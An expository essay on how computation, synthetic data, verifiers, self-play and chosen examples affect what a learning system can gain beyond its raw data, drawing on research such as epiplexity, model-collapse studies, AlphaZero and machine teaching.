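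The proof turns any good forecaster into a test. Fair coin tosses produce each n-bit string with probability 2^(−n). Suppose a fast program assigns some strings a probability at least 2^t times higher. Probabilities add up to one, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2^(−t). If the generator's outputs were among them noticeably more often, you could recognise the generator by checking the probability the program assigns to a string. No fast test can do that, so the outputs are among them with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε. Summing over t from 1 to n shows that the program can save at most 1 + nε bits on average.

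The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. They do if one-way functions exist, and modern cryptography depends on that, but nobody has proved it.

The generator increases the learner's uncertainty by turning a short string into one that a fast learner cannot predict at all. In the staircase example, by contrast, processing made something easier to predict. The generator's output also contains almost nothing to learn, since its epiplexity is at most c + nε.

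A designer can save a learner with limited computation nearly a million bits by giving it the 256-bit seed. For a learner with correct probabilities and unlimited computation, a design of L bits could never be worth more than L bits. Such a learner could compare all 2^256 seeds with the output so far, and it would lose at most 256 bits in total before it identified the right one. This limit does not apply to a learner that cannot do the search.

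If a short, fast program can undo the processing, the processing cannot add much to the two-part code, because the learner could undo it and use its old forecasts. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise generating synthetic data with functions that are hard to invert. But a pseudorandom generator is also hard to invert, so following this advice does not guarantee that the data will contain anything to learn.

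Finzi and colleagues also prove, again assuming that one-way functions exist, that there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a trillion bits of data, this lower bound is only on the order of 40 bits, so the case that computation can create a lot of structure depends on experiments.

### Three rules for a row of cells

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule gives the next state for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

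Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, with a separate set of networks for each of three rules. They ran each random row for 1,000 steps before using it as a starting row, to get past its early, less interesting behaviour. They estimated the epiplexity and time-bounded entropy of 100 million tokens of final rows, given the starting rows. Someone who knows the rule and the starting row has no uncertainty, in Shannon's sense, about the final row.

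| Rule | A cell's next state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low | Fell quickly to the optimum |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | High | Low | Made no progress |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is on | Medium | High | Kept falling slowly |

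Rule 15 only shifts the row to the right and flips every cell at each step, so there is little to learn. Rules 30 and 54 are about equally simple and take the same computation to run, but the networks could not distinguish rule 30's output from noise. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and the networks could keep learning more about them.

The result for Rule 30 depends on the kind of predictor. An ordinary program can compute 48 steps for 64 cells with 3,072 look-ups in an eight-entry table. The networks did badly because they had to produce the final row without writing out the rows in between. A designer could solve the problem for all three rules by giving the learner the eight-bit rule and a way to run it.

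In another experiment, with rule 54 and 64 steps, Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict only the final row and others to predict 16 rows, one for every four steps. With little computation, predicting only the final row worked better. Above a certain amount, predicting 16 rows suddenly gave a much shorter two-part code, and the epiplexity dropped, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule instead of a large catalogue of patterns. Predicting two, four or eight rows was no better than predicting only the last. A procedure therefore helps a learner only if the learner has enough computation to carry it out and the steps are small enough.

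*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to simulated financial crises. A risk model may have a lot to learn from the simulated prices, but the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply if the model also receives the simulator's code.

### Chess games in two orders

By the chain rule, two pieces of data contain the same total Shannon information in either order. A learner with limited computation may still find one order much harder. For example, if a file lists two primes and then their product, the learner can predict the product with one multiplication, but if the product comes first, it has to factor the product to predict the primes.

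Finzi and colleagues tested how this affects learning by training networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on games from Lichess, an online chess site. Each record contained a game's moves and the final board position. A network given the moves first can work out the final position by following them, while a network given the position first has to infer how the game might have reached it.

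The board-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning that the games were harder to predict but the networks learned more from them. The difference disappeared when very little computation was used, probably because small networks learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

They then trained a 10-million-parameter network of each kind on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The two networks did about equally well on hard chess puzzles, which required finding the best next moves. The board-first network was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Some of this advantage may come from the format, because the judging task showed a board followed by an answer, as in board-first training, while the puzzles were sequences of moves, as in moves-first training. Still, the board-first network did no worse on the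 puzzles, where the format favoured the other network.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner takes in, whatever that structure is about, so Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task. A forecaster could learn a great deal from a million chess games and be no better at predicting rain. The total amount of information in a dataset is an even worse guide. When they compared equal amounts of web text, chess games and small images, the images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99 percent of their information was unpredictable pixel detail.

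A designer who knows what the learner must predict should therefore measure usable information about that target. Epiplexity is more relevant when she must choose data before knowing what the learner will use them for.

### A proof and an attack that were already implied

Mathematical theorems follow from axioms, so a mind with unlimited computation would never need to be told one. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than the grid.

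In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, its proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number (OpenAI, 2026). The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model needed no new observations, and most of what it used was already in print. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) rewrote the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and traced its main ideas to earlier papers. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, and known theorems show that suitable ones exist. Letting the complexity grow without limit was new for this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that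 the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming."

Even so, mathematicians had missed the proof for 80 years. Thomas Bloom thinks finding it required someone to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems were worth exploring, and know the right parts of number theory. Few people were likely to meet all of these conditions.

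Timothy Gowers, another of the mathematicians, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t to complete the proof, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t,

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. With 20 bits of hints, that is about a million attempts. Gowers's first hint for this proof is to look for a counterexample, which might take one bit in a book of standard hints. It is worth more than one bit to someone who doubts that a counterexample exists. For example, an expert who thought there was a 5 percent chance that the conjecture was false would gain 4.3 bits from learning that it was. A later hint, which Gowers got from Sawin, concerns the choice of number systems. Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, but he calls this speculation.

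The finished proof was itself a large hint to other people. According to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

The same kind of help had a measurable effect on the computation needed to attack HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system that an international team, including Leiden researchers, designed to withstand quantum computers. An attacker with unlimited computation could forge signatures using only public information, so HAWK's security depends on how long a forgery would take in practice.

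Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster attack on the HAWK signature scheme. HAWK uses a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would give a better attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently until the model found one. For HAWK-256, a small version, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 units to 2^38. If each unit took a billionth of a second, the time would fall from about 585 years to under five minutes. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical.

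HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model's work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The model read the published research, and a researcher who was not an expert on lattices gave it occasional guidance, mostly about managing the project. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on July 29, 2026, HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the US government's standardisation process.

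The value of knowing the symmetry depends on how much computation the attacker can do. An attacker limited to 2^30 units of work will almost certainly fail even with the symmetry. At 2^70 units, the attacker will succeed either way, and the symmetry only saves time. Between those amounts, knowing the symmetry can let an attacker learn the whole secret key instead of nothing about it.

### What a designer can hand over

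So the engineer can still help her forecaster even after giving it every reading she has. If she has more computing power or a better algorithm, she can give it results it could not have worked out in time.

A key is the answer to one hard search. It is short, and the learner can often check it immediately, for example by multiplying two factors. But it works only for the messages or records it belongs to.

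A lemma is more general. For example, the symmetry in HAWK's lattice speeds up attacks on every HAWK key. But checking a lemma can take a lot of work. Anthropic could verify the HAWK attack by running it on a small version of HAWK. In the same project, the model spent a week finding a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A learner that has to check such a result itself saves less work than one that can rely on the designer.

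A representation is a new description of the inputs, like the third number in the staircase example. The "analysis" in conventional weather forecasting is also a representation, and it is much easier to forecast from than the raw readings.

A designer can also replace a slow calculation with a fast approximation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes how particle physicists do this. Their theory fixes the probability of every possible detector reading, but the formula is far too complicated to evaluate, so they simulate collisions instead. A thorough analysis may need a billion collisions or more. A full simulation takes 1 to 10 seconds per collision, so a billion would take one processor 32 to 320 years. Neural networks trained on such simulations can generate similar readings 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. Physicists have to check the networks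 carefully, because small errors could lead to false discoveries.

Computation cannot replace a missing observation. The detectors in a particle collider keep data from only some collisions, and Grosso and colleagues note that later analysis cannot recover what the experiment did not record.

### Whether computation creates information

Xu and colleagues write that computation can "create usable information" and that this invalidates the data-processing inequality. Zhang and colleagues use the same measure but argue that the inequality still holds, because a new feature "can only make existing information more usable."

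The two groups mostly disagree about a word. The lowest loss that a limited set of predictors can achieve is

H_V(U|D) = H(U|D) + G,

where G is the smallest average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the forecasts of any predictor in V. Processing the data can reduce G, but it cannot reduce H(U|D). In the staircase example, H(U|D) is zero throughout, and the designer's extra number reduces G from one bit to zero. Xu and colleagues count a fall in G as new information, while Zhang and colleagues keep the term for a fall in H(U|D). Both would predict the same loss for the same learner.

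It is a mistake to prove a claim in one sense and then use it in the other. For instance, the data-processing inequality puts no limit on how far G can fall, so it does not rule out a system improving by playing against itself or by training on synthetic data, although it can seem to.

Nottingham objects that whoever chooses a helpful function supplies information by choosing it. This objection is weaker here than it was for the function that subtracted an unknown mean, because the public key determines the private key, and HAWK's published design determines the symmetry of its lattice. The learner already has the evidence needed to choose the right function, although choosing it takes work.

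A designer who can offer only computation can save the learner at most G bits. As the learner gets faster, V includes more predictors and G shrinks. For example, a private key helps a reader less as the reader gets better at factoring large numbers, and eventually it doesn't help at all. But a reading from a new weather station lowers H(U|D) however much the forecaster can compute.

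## Whether a system can teach itself from data it generates

A forecaster can produce as much data as anyone wants. The engineer could have hers generate a million imaginary winters and train a new version on them. If the new version learns from nothing else, everything it knows about the weather has come through a chain:

W → D → Q → S → R.

W is the world, D the original data, Q the model trained on them, S the synthetic data the model generates, and R the successor trained on S. Applying the data-processing inequality to each link gives

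I(W;R) ≤ I(W;S) ≤ I(W;Q) ≤ I(W;D).

The successor can't have more information about the weather than the first model had, and the first model can't have more than the archives.

The argument assumes that nothing except S reaches the successor. Most real training methods let something else in.

| What the successor trains on | What else reaches it | New information about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | Nothing | None |
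| That output and the original data | The original data | None beyond the original data |
| That output and fresh real data | New observations | Whatever the observations add |
| Output that a person or better-informed model has filtered | The verifier's knowledge, through its choices | At most what the verifier knows |
| Output scored by game rules or a proof checker | The rules | None if the learner already has the rules, but the scores can save it computation |

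### How copying loses rare outcomes

Suppose a successor trains only to predict unlimited synthetic data from the original model. If Q is the original model's distribution and R is the successor's, the successor's expected log loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). This is lowest when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Hector Zenil and colleagues, starts from this point.

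With limited data, the successor is usually worse than a copy. Suppose a model gives snow in Lyon a probability of 1 percent each day. It generates 100 days, and its successor's forecast is the share of those days that had snow. There is a 37 percent chance that none did, in which case the successor gives snow a probability of zero, so neither it nor any later generation generates a snowy day. By the tenth generation, snow has disappeared in about 84 percent of runs. A model that gives snow a probability of zero will have an infinite log loss the first time it actually snows.

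Averaged over many runs, the forecast for snow stays at 1 percent, because it rises in some runs and vanishes in others. Eventually 99 percent of runs never forecast snow and 1 percent forecast it every day. Zenil and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two generated outcomes differ. On average, each generation of N examples reduces that chance by 1/N of its value. The chance halves in about 69 generations with 100 examples per generation, and in about 693,000 with a million.

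This problem became widely known as *model collapse* in 2023 and 2024. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

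Even with no original data, the decline was limited. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in the 2023 version of this experiment, perplexity on real text levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the log loss in bits per token, so this is an extra 0.17 to 0.58 bits per token.) They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said it wasn't because the error had stopped rising.

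### Replacing data and adding to them

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst predictions about training on generated data depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their earlier data before training each new model. In practice, datasets have grown. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare data a serious threat.

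*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping old data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely anyway. Old data contain nothing new about the world, so keeping them can at best preserve what the first model could have learned.

Improvement requires fresh data, and Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculate how much. In their simplified language model, each generation trains on n examples. A share α comes from the real world and the rest from the latest model, and the learner does not know which are which. If n and α stay fixed, the expected squared error eventually settles at the first model's error divided by

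1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)².

With 100 examples per generation and no fresh data, the final error is 100 times the first model's. It is 34 times with 1 percent fresh data, 5 times with 10 percent, and 1.3 times with 50 percent. The final error never falls below the first model's unless the number of examples per generation grows. If that number grows without limit and the share of fresh data stays above some positive level, the error goes to zero.

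The share of fresh data can even shrink towards zero, provided it does so slowly. Zenil and colleagues work this out for a case without sampling noise. If real data makes up 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of successive generations, the initial error eventually disappears. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains.

These results seem to conflict with a finding, described in *Context Collapse* (2026), that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The results probably differ because the synthetic data come from different kinds of sources. If a fixed, flawed source supplies 0.1 percent of the examples, more data will only bring the learner closer to that flawed mixture. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's model, the source of the synthetic data improves along with the learner.

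Filtering out synthetic data can increase a model's final error. Suppose a tenth of the examples are real, and a filter keeps 90 percent of the real ones and 20 percent of the synthetic ones. The real share rises to a third, but only 27 of every 100 examples remain. By Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula, the final error is about 28 percent higher than without the filter. The filter removes synthetic examples that preserve some of what earlier generations learned from real data.

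Average performance can also hide the damage. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), language models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies showed growing demographic disparities even as their perplexity improved. The effect was strongest when the models trained on their own output.

### Filtering with a verifier

Developers usually have a person, a program or another model check synthetic data before they train on it, and they discard what fails. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a model trains repeatedly on the examples that such a verifier accepts.

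The main experiment started with an image generator trained on only 500 real images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new images, a verifier picked the most realistic 10 percent for each digit, and the generator trained on those. The quality measure was FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The best generator reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, quality fell sharply.

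But the verifier had trained on 60,000 real images, so most of what the generator gained may have come from them. Verifiers trained on fewer images helped less, and with some, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The information passed through the verifier's many decisions to accept or reject an image. If a verifier accepts one image in ten, each decision carries at most 0.47 bits, but 100,000 decisions can carry up to 47,000 bits.

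In a second experiment, a language model summarised news articles for 15 rounds and trained on the 12.5 percent of its summaries that best matched summaries written by people. Its scores rose and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around the starting level. The verifier used the human-written summaries, so it again supplied evidence from outside the model.

For linear regression, Yi and colleagues prove that with enough accepted examples, the learner's estimate converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges but not the value it converges to.

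A learner can therefore improve for a while and then get worse. For example, suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's belief is centred on 1, and the learner starts at −2. If each round moves the learner a fifth of the remaining distance towards the verifier's belief, it reaches about 0.02 after five rounds, close to the true value. If it continues, it approaches 1. Someone needs independent evidence about the true value to know when to stop.

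A verifier can also share the generator's mistakes. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models on digit sequences and isolated the part of each model's predictions that no mixture of simple rules could explain. Those parts correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. The researchers call this finding exploratory, but it is a reason for caution when a model judges the output of another model in its family.

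### How AlphaZero taught itself

The rules of chess are a perfect verifier of who won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind used the rules of each game to train AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a board position and gives a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It tends to explore moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, and that it has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that choose each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules give the result, z, as 1 for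 a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities, p, towards those from the search, π, and the last discourages large parameters. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually better than p, so the network is not simply copying itself.

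For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A network starts by forecasting even odds for every pile. Looking one move ahead, the program finds that a pile of one or two is a win for the player to move, because taking the whole pile wins under the rules. Once the network has learned this, the program can find that a pile of three is lost, since either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. In the next round of training it finds that four and five are wins, and in the round after that it finds that six is lost. A network that only imitated its own moves would keep forecasting even odds.

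Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the games that they built into AlphaZero. They gave it the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves and score games. They arranged its inputs and outputs to match the board, and used the rules to encode details such as castling. They also scaled its random exploration to the typical number of legal moves and ended very long chess and shogi games as draws. Besides this knowledge, they supplied the search method, the network, the training procedure and 5,000 specialised processors to generate games.

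Some of these choices only saved computation. When AlphaZero's designers replaced the board-shaped encoding of chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. The designers left this fact out of AlphaZero, which still won 60 out of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

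AlphaZero trained for chess on 44 million games it played against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show how hard it is to trace where a model's information comes from. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, yet the trained network is large and plays far better than any person. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the rules of chess determine the value of every position. A learner with the rules and unlimited computation would have nothing left to find out. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about 10^47. Examining them all at a billion billion positions a second would take about 3 × 10^21 years. Self-play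 gave AlphaZero a good approximation of those values in nine hours, which reduced the loss due to limited computation.

AlphaZero even learned something about people. It discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings and played them frequently in training, although it had never seen a human game. People and AlphaZero both look for good moves under the same rules, so they tend to find the same ones. But for anyone who already has the rules and unlimited computation, AlphaZero's games contain no further information about human habits, such as which opening a particular player will choose next week.

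### Whether improvement needs an outside criterion

Zenil and colleagues argue that a system does not improve just by training on its own output. If it reproduces its output exactly, it stays the same. If sampling noise makes it drift, the change may be good or bad. For the change to be an improvement, something other than the system's agreement with itself must distinguish better from worse, such as an experiment, a proof checker, a test of a program's speed or the rules of a game. They therefore count AlphaZero as support for their argument, because the rules determine who won regardless of what it has learned.

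They also tested a program on 48 hidden rules chosen from a set of 11,250. Each rule produces a sequence of ones and zeros, and the program started with the first eight digits. Over 14 cycles, one version of the program added its own predictions to its evidence, a second received the true value of a random digit in each cycle, and a third chose which digit to ask about.

| Source of new digits | Correct predictions (%) | Hidden rule found (%) |
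|---|---|---|
| The program's own predictions | 53.8 | 2.1 |
| True digits, chosen at random | 99.0 | 87.5 |
| True digits, chosen by the program | 100 | 100 |

All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement could not show which ones were improving. Zenil and colleagues call the source of the true digits a "verifier", but it supplies new data. Picking one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, so a program with eight true digits and up to 14 more should usually succeed. The experiment confirms that observations help, but it does not test whether checking alone would.

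Training with *verifiable rewards* is a better test. A language model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. If the program compares answers with a key the model has never seen, the key may contain new information. If it checks a proof, the result already follows from the axioms and the proof, and the model could in principle have checked the proof itself. Such a checker does not depend on how the model tends to answer, but it may use only information the model already has. The argument therefore concerns what the model is trained towards and does not require new information about the world.

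A model can also improve in some respects without a checker. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions at random, giving its favoured answer with 60 percent probability, and the favoured answer is right 60 percent of the time. Its answers are then right 52 percent of the time. Now suppose it answers each question 25 times and takes a majority vote, and a successor is trained to give each answer as often as that answer would win such a vote. The successor gives the favoured answer 85 percent of the time, and its answers are right 57 percent of the time. But its probabilities are now too confident, so its expected log loss rises from 0.97 bits to 1.22. Whether this counts as improvement depends on whether the user wants correct answers or accurate probabilities.

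Zenil and colleagues would reply that majority voting adds a new objective, which then becomes part of the system. That is fair, but it makes their claim harder to refute, because almost any successful method could count as having an added criterion. They do say that it would count against their claim if a system that only matched distributions, with no independent evaluation or explicit search for underlying rules, kept making externally confirmed discoveries in changing fields.

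They also concede that the data-processing inequality cannot settle the question, because every method obeys it, whether it works or not. In their example, a list of 1,024 places contains a single 1, and the rest are zeros. The full list determines where the 1 is, but a learner that has checked only half the places has on average 5.5 of the 10 bits needed to locate it. Another method might check the places faster, but the inequality gives no reason to prefer either method.

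The argument therefore limits self-improvement less than the chain from world to successor seemed to, because it applies only to models that do nothing but imitate their own output. Zenil and colleagues themselves say that some of the most advanced AI systems, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical language models. They consider these systems better able to discover underlying rules, though still limited.

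### Where the rules settle the answer

How far a system can get by teaching itself depends on what it is trying to predict. If a learner with unlimited computation could work out the answer from what it already has, self-generated data can help one with limited computation get closer to that answer. Examples include the best move in a chess position, whether a proof is valid, and what a program will output on a given input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that AlphaGo's successors could generate their own training data only because they had precise rules, and that this requirement limits where the method applies.

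Data that a learner generates itself cannot supply facts that its existing data do not determine. No amount of self-play can reveal whether a new drug causes headaches, what a customer wants, or whether a sensor has come loose.

Many tasks have some parts that a system can check by itself and others that require outside information. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but not that the statement captures what the mathematician meant. A program that rewrites its own code can prove that the new version gives the same outputs, but it usually has to run the new version on a particular machine to find out how much faster it is there.

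Self-generated data also has mixed value in weather forecasting. If the engineer's forecaster has the equations of physics, it can simulate storms more severe than any in its archives and learn what the equations imply about them. This might improve its forecasts of real storms. But if the equations produce too much drizzle, the simulated winters will too, and the forecaster will need measurements from real rain gauges to detect the error.

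## When the designer chooses what the learner sees

Designers often decide what a learner will observe, and this changes the limits discussed so far, which all take the learner's data as given. Finzi and colleagues note that most learning theory also treats the training data as fixed and concentrates on the choice of model.

Adding a sensor is the simplest case. In the valve example, a reading from the designer's sensor halved the learner's uncertainty. A designer with no evidence about the valve could achieve the same reduction by installing such a sensor for the learner. She would have to know that the sensor responds to the valve and tell the learner how often it errs.

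### Finding a cut-off among 1,000 tiles

A designer can also choose which observations to make with the sensors the learner already has. Suppose a factory has fired 1,000 tiles, each at a slightly higher temperature than the one before, and every tile fired above a certain temperature has a hidden crack. The cut-off may fall before the first tile, after the last, or between any two neighbours, so there are 1,001 possibilities. If they are equally likely, finding the cut-off takes log₂ 1001, or about 10 bits. An X-ray shows without error whether a tile is cracked.

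X-raying ten random tiles leaves 166 possible cut-offs on average and gives the learner about 2.9 bits. The first X-ray gives 0.72 bits on average and the tenth only 0.13, because by then the learner can infer the state of most tiles. To be certain of the cut-off, the learner has to see the tile on each side of it, which takes 667 random X-rays on average.

In *active learning*, the learner picks its own examples. Here it should X-ray tile 500 first. The cut-off is higher if that tile is whole and lower if it is cracked. Each X-ray halves the range, so ten are always enough. The designer who programs this rule doesn't need to know where the cut-off is, because the information comes from the X-rays. With her rule, each X-ray gives almost one bit of information, and one bit is the most a yes-or-no result can give on average.

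A teacher who knows the cut-off can teach it with two tiles. She shows the learner that tile 617 is whole and tile 618 is cracked, which leaves only one possible cut-off. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1. To locate it to within 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, about ten queries of its own, or two examples from a teacher.

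### How two results can convey 10 bits

Two yes-or-no results have only four possible combinations, so they can't carry more than two bits on average. If someone chose tiles 617 and 618 without knowing the cut-off, the results would carry 0.97 bits on average. Most likely, both tiles would be whole or both would be cracked, which would leave hundreds of possible cut-offs. The chance that the first is whole and the second cracked is 1 in 1,001, and that outcome reveals all 10 bits. The teacher gets this rare outcome every time because she picks the tiles after learning the cut-off.

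A learner that knows how the teacher picks tiles can ignore the X-rays, because in any pair she shows, the first tile is whole and the second is cracked. The learner gets all its information from the tile numbers. The teacher can show any of 999 neighbouring pairs, tile 1 alone if every tile is cracked, or tile 1,000 alone if none is, which makes 1,001 possible messages. All 10 bits come from the teacher's own evidence, as the data-processing inequality requires.

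### Machine teaching

*Machine teaching* is the search for training data that will lead a particular learner to a model the teacher already has in mind. The teacher may need to do this because she can't give the learner the model directly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can sort rocks correctly but can't copy that ability into a student's head, so she has to pick good rocks to show. They compare the training data to a coded message that the learning algorithm decodes.

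The teacher therefore has to know the decoder. Suppose she wants to teach the line y = x to a learner that fits lines through the origin but prefers shallow slopes. From a single example (x, y), the learner estimates the slope as

xy / (x² + λ),

where λ measures the strength of its preference. If λ is 1, the true example (1, 1) teaches a slope of one half. The false example (1, 2) teaches the correct slope of 1. But if the teacher has misjudged the learner and λ is really 2, the same false example teaches a slope of two thirds. The best training data for a learner may thus be untrue, and the best data for one learner may mislead another.

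*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines a measure that doesn't depend on the learner's algorithm. The *teaching dimension* is the number of correctly labelled examples a teacher needs, in the hardest case, to rule out every possibility but the true one. For the tiles, it is two. The examples must work for any learner that keeps only the possibilities consistent with its data, so the teacher and learner can't rely on a private code, such as an agreement that tile 617 stands for a certain cut-off whether or not it is cracked. A learner that picks its own examples can't be sure of finishing with fewer examples than the teaching dimension.

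The number of possibilities is a poor guide to how hard they are to teach. Suppose instead that at most one of the 1,000 tiles is cracked, and it could be any of them, which again gives 1,001 possibilities. If tile 617 is cracked, the teacher only has to show that tile. If none is cracked, she has to show all 1,000, because each whole tile rules out only one possibility. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, the highest it can be for a set of this size. Goldman and Kearns prove that when the teaching dimension is at this maximum, there is always one possibility whose removal reduces it to one. Here it is the possibility that every tile is whole.

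A learner with a suitable bias needs fewer examples. In *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017), the teacher and learner agree in advance which possibilities the learner will prefer when several fit the examples. In the cut-off problem, the learner could assume that every tile is whole until it sees a cracked one, which means picking the latest cut-off consistent with its data. The teacher then never needs more than one example, here that tile 618 is cracked. Gao and colleagues show that one example is enough to identify a cut-off on a continuous line exactly if the teacher and learner share a preference, and that no finite number is enough if they don't. By their standard this isn't a private code, because extra correct examples never change the learner's answer.

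### When the learner misreads the selection

Chosen examples can be true and still mislead. *Categorizing Selection Effects* retells an old story in which Diagoras was shown pictures of people who had prayed and survived shipwrecks, as evidence that prayer saves lives. He asked where the pictures were of those who had prayed and drowned.

Suppose a designer tosses a fair coin 100 times and shows the learner only the 50 heads. A learner that assumes these tosses were not selected and uses Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of 98 percent on the next toss, so its expected log loss is 2.9 bits. With no data, its expected loss would have been one bit. If the designer tosses the coin 1,000 times and shows the 500 heads, the expected loss rises to 4.5 bits, so more data selected this way makes the learner's forecasts worse. But a learner that knows it has seen every head from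 100 tosses can infer that the other 50 were tails and forecast 50 percent.

Knowing the selection rule can also make an example much more informative. If the learner sees only that tile 617 is whole and assumes somebody picked it at random, 384 possible cut-offs remain. If it knows the teacher always shows the last whole tile, only one remains. But a learner that expects a helpful teacher and gets a random tile will usually become certain of the wrong cut-off.

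People seem to make similar inferences. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people taught others the position of a hidden rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. Teachers tended to mark points near the corners, and these helped learners more than random points did. When the experimenters told learners that the helpful points were random, the learners did worse. By Goldman and Kearns's standard, a teacher needs two opposite corners and four points just outside to identify a rectangle on a grid, but a learner that expects its teacher to mark the corners needs only the two corners.

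Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give a formula for how such a teacher chooses. If L(h|d) is the probability that the learner would give the true hypothesis h after seeing the data d, the teacher picks d with probability

L(h|d)^α / Σ L(h|d′)^α,

where the sum covers all the data she could show. When α is zero, she picks at random, and as α grows, she increasingly favours the most convincing data. To teach "even numbers", the examples 2, 18 and 202 are better than 2, 2 and 2, although a random draw from a finite list of even numbers is equally likely to produce either.

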